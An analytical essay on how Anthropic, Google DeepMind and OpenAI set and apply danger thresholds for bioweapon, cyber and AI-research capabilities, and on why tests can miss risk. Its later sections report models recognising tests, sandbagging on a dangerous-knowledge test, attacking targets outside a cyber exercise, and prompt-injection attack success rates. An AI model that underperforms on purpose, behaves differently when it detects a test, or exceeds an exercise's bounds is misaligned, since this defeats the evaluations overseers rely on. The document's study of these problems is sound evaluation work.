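Anthropic first strengthened its safeguards under this default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the release as the policy's first real test.

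The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Under the cutoffs Anthropic had set, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk.

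People without AI scored 25% on average. Those with Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%. The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. All participants made critical errors. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower cutoff of 2.8, so Anthropic would have passed the model if it had applied the cutoff mechanically, but it decided that the result was too close to the cutoff to rule out danger.

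That was a sensible decision with groups this small. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 points around both the 25% and the 63%. If this is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6.

No model could have reached the upper cutoff. When the group without AI scores 25%, even a perfect score with AI is only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative upper cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. A developer that states a cutoff as a ratio should check that it can be reached given the comparison group's score.

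Other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions.

| Test | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
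| Evading the checks of companies that make DNA | One complete, workable design that evades several checks | Not reached |

The image questions no longer distinguished between models, because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average. Anthropic also considered the knowledge questions unreliable because they depended on human grading. In the remaining results, the model scored above the upper cutoff on one virology task and between the two cutoffs on the other.

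Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on those virology tasks, in the middle zone on both. Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation in such cases. Anthropic used the uplift trial and Deloitte's experts for this, and concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards. The two-cutoff design worked fairly well here because Anthropic had other evidence to use when a score fell in the middle.

None of this establishes that the tests measured the danger itself. Ho and Berg (2025) raised that question a few weeks after the release in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic described written trials as substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill, but it applied a similar uplift cutoff to them to be conservative.

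### The zone of ambiguity

The uncertainty about Opus 4 turned out to be typical. Anthropic (2026) calls it the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

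This was one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But Anthropic's own uncertainty weakened its case, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

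Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets capability thresholds but no test cutoffs. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, in which it assesses the overall level of risk and supports that assessment with evidence about its models, the threats and its safeguards.

An argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but it is also harder to fail. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to add safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't automatically require safeguards when it can't rule that out. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

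The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its confidence in words. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend) that nobody has noticed. The report supports this with four claims, each of which makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent of one another. If all four claims could fail for the same reason, for instance because the models behave differently when they detect a test, "very unlikely" would be too strong.

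### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of them and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** is significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
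- **CB-2** is the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A well-funded team would have to be able to complete the whole project with the model, from design to use, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treated the model as over the CB-1 threshold, although it found it hard to say this with full confidence. The model scored 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks, against a benchmark of 80%. It scored 56% on the image questions, where experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic said it would classify a model this strong as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

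Anthropic concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold but "near the border". The strongest evidence that it might be above the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six teams, each with one biologist and one expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the other three teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

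With only six teams, the result could easily be luck. If specialist and non-specialist teams were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The result would be less likely if specialists still had an advantage, so it suggests that the model narrowed the gap. It can't show that the gap disappeared, and it covers only one field, in which publishing the results was safe.

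Anthropic also tested the model on predicting how well RNA sequences would work and designing better ones. It compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, the model beat three-quarters of them at design and 90% at prediction.

The main evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 was that it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

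These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, but the outcome also depended on the wording of the threshold. Version 2.2 set the corresponding threshold at a substantial boost to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances. Under the 2025 wording and default, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the model as over the threshold.

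Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold again on May 26, 2026, two weeks before the release, to match the threat more closely. A developer may have good reasons to correct a threshold when a model comes near it, because the wording is then getting its first serious use, but that is also when the developer has the most to gain from raising it.

The verdict made less difference to the safeguards than to security. Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be below CB-2 but still gave it new filters that restrict advanced biology research. Its plan for models over CB-2 calls for much the same protection, along with advice to policymakers about specific threats. For models over CB-2, Anthropic also recommends that the industry adopt security close to the second-highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. It kept its existing, weaker security for Mythos 5, and acknowledged that a determined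 and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without safeguards.

In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as over CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave the model the same protections as the older Opus 4.8 because it judged Opus 5 no riskier than Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 on both thresholds. That time, specialists did slightly better than non-specialists in the rice exercise, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 verdict depends mostly on weaknesses people observed while working with the model, not on automated tests.

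The most recent case is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released it in November together with Fable 5.2, which it says has strong biology safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what score would have put it over that threshold. In the latest exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a cutoff, nobody outside the company can say whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 6 would change its conclusion.

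The threshold for automated AI research has caused a sharper dispute. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Mythos 5 had already passed the automated tests that could have ruled out its reaching the threshold, so Anthropic relied on its staff's experience with the model and the overall trend in capabilities. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

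Speeding up research doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic also revised this threshold in July so that a steady pace of progress would not count as crossing it, even if the pace would be much slower without AI. But an estimate of 1.9 with a range up to three would make it very hard to rule out a doubling, and under version 2.2 that would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

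### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. An alert leads to a closer review and gives Google time to prepare safeguards.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025, and Google expected that a model might reach the capability threshold within months. Gemini 3 Pro set off the same alert that November, but Google still judged it below the capability threshold. If that judgment was right, the alert gave more than half a year's warning. The weapons alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in summer 2025 also came early, since Google later ruled out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

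Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in 2026, allows the company to move an alert threshold after a review. This is useful when an alert keeps flagging models that turn out to be harmless, but it can also use up the safety margin. Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, the alert threshold is 80, and models gain at most 15 points between tests. A model at 82 sets off the alert, reviewers decide that it is safe, and Google raises the alert threshold to 90. The next round of testing might then find a model at 89, which sets off no alert, and the round after that one at 104. With the alert threshold at 80, the model at 89 would have given a warning in time. (The numbers are invented.)

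A safer rule would let Google raise the alert threshold only if the review had also produced a better estimate of where danger begins. One harmless flagged model is weak evidence that the threshold was too low, because an alert that comes early enough to be useful will always flag some models that are not yet dangerous.

Google's 2026 framework also includes "tracked capability levels" for abilities that would pose less extreme risks than those at its capability thresholds. Google can report that a model has reached one of these levels before the model becomes severely dangerous.

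Google ruled out the weapons threshold for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but according to Mowshowitz it could not rule out several thresholds for the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Google's default is to treat a threshold it cannot rule out as reached, so it is now in roughly the position Anthropic was in with Opus 4, although Google's alerts gave it more notice.

### OpenAI's "High" level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

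OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with whatever else was available at the time, the measured uplift would shrink as other companies released stronger models, even if the danger to the public grew. Anthropic similarly defines CB-2 by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

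OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run often, then does deeper studies if the results suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal safety group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The test cutoffs are only indicators, so a high score alone does not determine how the model is classified.

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach its High capability threshold in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High and added the corresponding safeguards.

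That precaution became OpenAI's usual practice. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI could not establish that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish, but it could not rule it out.

This approach has a drawback that grows over time. Once a developer treats every leading model as High, the label no longer distinguishes a model that barely raised concern from one that is far more dangerous. The developer then has to rely on the next level up to tell them apart. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, that level describes a much more extreme ability, and neither company has yet applied its default to it as readily.

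### Do these thresholds favour a verdict of "not crossed"?

Some critics think the upper thresholds have a built-in bias towards a verdict of "not crossed". gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement have this effect when a threshold describes a complete dangerous ability. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that the same uncertainty would favour caution.

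The first part of the argument is right about how such thresholds work. Suppose a model must be able to help with six steps to be dangerous, and testers judge each step separately. Suppose also that when a model is dangerous, testers have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a serious weakness at each step. If one weakness is enough for a verdict of "not crossed", the process will miss 47% of dangerous models.

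A warning level at four steps out of six would miss the same model less than 2% of the time, but it would raise more false alarms. A weaker model that looks strong on each step half the time would reach the warning level in 34% of cases, compared with under 2% for the full threshold. These figures assume independent judgments. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous models makes sense if a warning leads to moderate safeguards and closer study, but not if it halts a release.

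In Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to rare insights from a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model a 4. If only a 4 counts towards CB-2, a model's rating could rise from 1 to 3 without changing whether Anthropic judges it to be over the threshold. Anthropic also can't test whether the designs its models produce would work, so it will always lack some of the evidence that a model is over the threshold.

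The bias also comes from where Anthropic places the burden of proof. CB-1, like CB-2, describes a complete ability, yet Anthropic has treated successive models as over CB-1 despite very similar gaps in the evidence. It assumes that a strong model is over CB-1 unless compelling evidence shows otherwise, whereas for CB-2 it weighs the evidence on both sides and decides which is stronger. Applying the CB-1 default to CB-2 would remove most of the bias without adding new levels.

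That would be burdensome, since developers might spend years applying safeguards their models don't need. Intermediate levels are less burdensome, and developers have already used some. Google's alert thresholds are one example, and Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour software tasks were another. Anthropic also suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

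A warning level does little unless reaching it triggers a response. In the RNA task, Anthropic set a "benchmark of notable capability" at the 75th percentile of human participants. Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5 passed it, but Anthropic had not tied any particular safeguard to that result. It added biology filters to Fable 5 in a separate decision. A better rule would have tied the filters to the benchmark in advance, so that outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

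The level also needs a measurement whose results don't reverse by chance. If the level had been "non-specialists with the model do at least as well as specialists", Mythos 5 would have reached it in June, and Mythos 5.1, which is generally more capable, might have fallen short in September. Such reversals are likely with five or six teams per exercise. Developers could run larger exercises or, once any model has reached the level, keep the safeguards in place until better evidence justifies removing them.

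Small differences between successive models are another reason to define the levels in advance. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on creative biology questions, it declined to treat a score similar to the previous model's as strong evidence of safety, because a series of gradual changes can cross an important threshold unnoticed. A fixed intermediate level prevents this because each model has to meet the same standard, however little it differs from the last one.

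### Which rules state a probability?

None of these threshold rules includes a probability that it will catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's numbers measured computation, time, test scores and uplift. Google gives its confidence in words, and OpenAI calls its decisions precautionary but doesn't specify how likely danger must be before it takes a precaution.

Anthropic could have applied a partial version as early as Opus 4 by requiring 95% confidence that a model's true uplift was below 2.8 times. If the reported spreads are standard deviations among about nine people per group, and all uplift values were about equally plausible beforehand, Opus 4 had roughly a 30% chance of being above 2.8 and would have failed. Sonnet 4 had around a 1% chance and would have passed.

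Anthropic made the same decisions by judgment. With the rule, though, outsiders would have known in advance how close to the threshold was too close, and a larger trial could have cleared a safe model with an uplift of 2.5. The rule would not have settled whether 2.8 was the right threshold, a figure Anthropic took from its own analysis of the threat.

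## When users, developers or the model work against the test

A 95% confidence requirement accounts for chance, such as which people joined a trial or which tasks went into a test, but not for anyone who looks for conditions under which the test gives the wrong answer. AI developers face this problem, while earthquake engineers don't, because the sand they test doesn't adapt to the test. Users may find better ways to draw out an ability than the testers did, a developer may profit from a low score, and a model may perform differently when it recognises a test.

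### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability, and there are 20 methods of drawing it out that the testers never tried, such as using other tools or splitting up the task differently. If each method has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tries all 20 has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 60 such methods, the chance rises to about 95%.

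This assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that one method's failure doesn't change the chance that another works. If they all rely on the same trick, they work or fail together, and trying all 20 still gives a 5% chance of success. If exactly one of the 20 works and nobody knows which, each has a 5% chance, but a person who tries them all is certain to succeed. An average success rate of 5% per method can therefore mean anything from a 5% to a 100% chance for someone who tries all 20.

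The methods for capping a miss rate give average-case guarantees. They limit the share of dangerous models that a screen misses, as long as new models and conditions resemble the calibration cases. A worst-case guarantee would cover every strategy an opponent could use within some limit, such as 1,000 attempts or a month of work. This is much harder to establish, because the tester first has to decide what the opponent can do, and a single successful attempt by the opponent disproves the guarantee.

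OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both single-attempt and repeated-attempt figures for attacks on the model's safeguards. In one set of tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model was reading, and it resisted 99.79% of them on average. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, counted repeated attempts directly. Its attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure is still an average over scenarios and over attacks that Gray Swan had already collected.

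OpenAI uses a stricter measure for attempts to talk the model out of its refusals. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. A test for dangerous abilities needs the same approach, since an attacker who finds one working method can reuse it and share it.

### Users who try harder than the testers

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the performance a better equipped or more patient user could get. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI abilities, argues that unless researchers report how they elicited a result, their claim about what a model can do is only a claim about their test set-up.

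Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers can badly underestimate a model. In one example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a cybersecurity test. When another team gave it better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The paper also cites earlier work in which improvements made after training brought models up to the level of much larger ones.

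Better measurements now exist for extra computation at the time of use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The models could also submit answers repeatedly. The gains, in percentage points, were:

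| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
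| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The second is the improvement from a model's first answer to its best result across any number of submissions.

A gain of 12 points would exceed the eight-point margin in the 100-task example. A model that scores 38 with a typical budget falls below the cutoff of 42, but with the larger budget it might score 50, the level at which danger begins.

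McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 cybersecurity challenges, with more worrying results. All ten were still improving at the largest budget of 50 million tokens. When a model is still improving at the end of a test, the tester hasn't found its limit, even for that one method.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait weeks to find out, and may not understand what went wrong. An allowance for repeated attempts should therefore probably be larger in cybersecurity than in biology.

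Scaffolding has also become easier to produce, since a strong model can write it for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), such scaffolding raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 0.275 on tasks about what other people believe and intend. All 72 runs beat the model's unaided score. Stronger models had less room to improve because they already got most of the tasks right.

McFadyen and colleagues found a different pattern on harder tasks, where newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly by solving problems that older models couldn't solve at all. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones. These findings are compatible because the gap between small-budget and large-budget scores shrinks on tasks that a model has nearly mastered and can grow on tasks at the edge of its ability. Hazard tests that are still informative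 usually consist of tasks at that edge.

### How testers try to keep up

The obvious remedy is to test the model as a capable attacker would use it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required testers to assume that attackers might get around the model's refusals or steal it, and therefore to test versions without safety training. Testers also had to consider tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as rarely as possible.

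The policy also required a safety margin for methods that might become widely accessible in the following months, but Anthropic admitted that their effects were very hard to estimate. Its forecasts of how much test results would improve were informal.

A developer can also correct for refusals after the test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and experts' consensus answers score 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, apparently well below them. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is probably a little too high. If the model had answered those questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the 80% cutoff.

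Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Access to unrestricted versions of the model and private fine-tuning tools can give testers that advantage over an amateur, but it may not be enough against a state. The advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so relying on it also means relying on the developer's security.

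A developer's safety policy has to specify which attackers its tests account for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company policies, gave one developer 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' resources. That developer's policy listed fine-tuning, tools and teams of cooperating models, but didn't specify what resources attackers were assumed to have. Without this information, an outsider can't judge whether a month of elicitation, for example, was enough.

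Google's tests for misuse have to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it can also judge a model's ability to do this from its own progress, with less need to guess what others might achieve.

I find this distinction reasonable, since a company that uses a model for research every day gets evidence that no short test could provide. It works less well for a new model that staff haven't yet learned to use. It also depends on the model doing its best when it helps with research.

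### Developers and Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A test score is useful because it usually rises and falls with the ability it is meant to measure. A developer that chooses between versions of a model partly by their scores will tend to favour changes that move the score, including those that don't affect the ability.

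Developers are tempted to push scores up on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic at first reported that the only questions it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, were the public training questions. It later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test questions. The published scores came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained on, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. But practice on very similar puzzles may have helped, and the correction shows that even a developer can lose track of what it has trained its model on.

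Old questions can distort hazard tests in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI added two new benchmarks because of concerns that models had already seen the older flaws.

A developer gains from a low score on a hazard test, because a high one can bring delays and expensive safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, and the model's unadjusted score on the 60-question biology test was 63%, well below the 80% cutoff. A company that reported only that score could pass the test by training its model to refuse, even though anyone who got round the refusals could still get the knowledge. OpenAI avoided this by publishing both the unadjusted and adjusted scores and using the higher one.

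Choosing which genuine results to report can have the same effect. In the 100-task example, a model at the danger level has a 4.4% chance of scoring below 42. If the developer runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 42 rises to 20%.

Outsiders could check for manipulated scores by looking for a suspicious number of results just under a cutoff. Claude Opus 4's uplift result would fit that pattern, but Anthropic added the stronger safeguards anyway. A single case proves little either way, so outsiders would need results from many models with published cutoffs. This check would also miss a developer that changed the threshold instead of the scores.

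Tests that the developer couldn't have trained on offer better protection. After it finished training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In its fixed tests of attempts to get round refusals, half the prompts came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. But a test stops offering this protection once the next model's training data include it, or once staff learn which changes improve the score. An outside organisation could keep a test useful for longer by keeping its questions secret, provided the developer couldn't work them out from repeated results.

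### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 test transcripts mixed with 333 records of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the answers were combined into a score.

The main measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, so today's models may well be better.

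Such measurements depend on details unrelated to a model's insight. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model might have this ability but never use it.

Developers can better measure whether a model recognises a test unprompted by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model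 in either direction.

How often a model mentions being tested depends heavily on how realistic the test is. When OpenAI reran about 54,000 past internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can therefore lower this rate by building tests from real work, but that is difficult for bioweapons because they have to avoid realistic work in that area.

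A model's written remarks about being tested also give only a minimum estimate of how often it is aware of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. To study this silent awareness, researchers can train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and check whether their methods find it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this, and its approach resembles the positive controls that Kaur recommends.

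### Does recognition change the result?

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, according to a review of earlier work in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and this had little effect on the models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested.

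In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work, and the models then scored as safer without any remarks about being tested. This makes it harder to distinguish a developer training to the test from a model recognising one. Descriptions of tests could also enter the training data by accident and improve the scores.

When OpenAI reran past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, but GPT-6 Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without mentioning them.

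Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake would be less dangerous than the result suggests.

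Most of these studies concern how a model chooses to behave. For a capability screen, the greater worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell about 16 points, from 84.8% to 68.9%, which is twice the margin in the 100-task example. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because the model was following instructions, the result shows that it can sandbag but not that it does so unprompted.

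Suspicion that models are sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, has already begun to affect how people interpret test results. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on some biology tests, though one outside evaluator found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, but different tests often give conflicting results, and OpenAI had also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. Testers would have to rule out sandbagging before they could treat a lower score as evidence of lower ability.

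### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from these problems that tests generally give a lower bound on a model's ability, while a developer needs an upper bound to rule out danger. If a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that their methods didn't work, and they have no principled way to tell whether a better method exists.

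A model's success on a test doesn't always establish a lower bound on its capability, because the model may have been lucky or have seen the answer, and success on the test task may not carry over to the real one. New questions and repeated trials can reduce these ordinary measurement problems. More testing doesn't settle the upper bound in the same way, because an untried method could always succeed where earlier ones failed.

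The GPT-6 Astra system card calls its results a lower bound and lists further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding as ways to get more from the model. A month earlier, in an update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That bound may cover every reasoning setting that OpenAI offers, but it doesn't cover what a user could achieve with better tools or 1,000 attempts.

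The best reply is that, for misuse, a developer needs to know only what people can get the model to do, not everything it could ever do, as Barnett and Thiergart themselves acknowledge. If skilled testers with an unrestricted model and a large budget fail, a novice with less skill, less access and a smaller budget will probably fail too. The case is stronger when performance stops improving well before the budget runs out, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor scaffolding can also cause a plateau.

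This leaves out attackers who are more skilled than the testers, as well as methods that people discover after release. It also leaves out a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to draw out. Fine-tuning on correct answers may overcome sandbagging, but only where testers have such answers, and they have none for a new kind of attack that no human knows how to carry out.

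Developers can also use a model's general ability to judge whether it is likely to be dangerous. A model that is mediocre at science and programming is unlikely to be outstanding at designing weapons, however much effort an attacker makes. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Google uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version needs a full reassessment. This evidence is harder to distort, because developers want high scores on general benchmarks and a sandbagging model would have to underperform on far more tasks.

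But general ability is a poor guide to the dangerous capabilities of a model with unusual training. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss. A comparison with an earlier model is also only as reliable as the assessment of that earlier model. If testers under-elicited Fable 5, the error carries over to every later model they clear by comparison with it.

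A third option is to accept the gap and make the safety margin large enough to cover it. The average gain on FrontierMath was 12 points, but gains varied widely, with a reported spread of 11 points. If that spread is the standard deviation among models, and the gains roughly follow a bell curve, the margin must be about 30 points to cover 95% of models. Allowing for luck in the choice of tasks raises it to about 32, which would lower the cutoff in the 100-task example from 42 to 18.

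That cutoff would flag almost every model that solves 30% of such tasks and about 73% of those that solve only 20%. A developer could accept this in a cheap first screen but not as a trigger for its strongest safeguards. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a larger budget added only 0.3 points, most of the same margin would be unnecessary. Each hazard test therefore needs its own measurement of the gap, preferably on several recent models.

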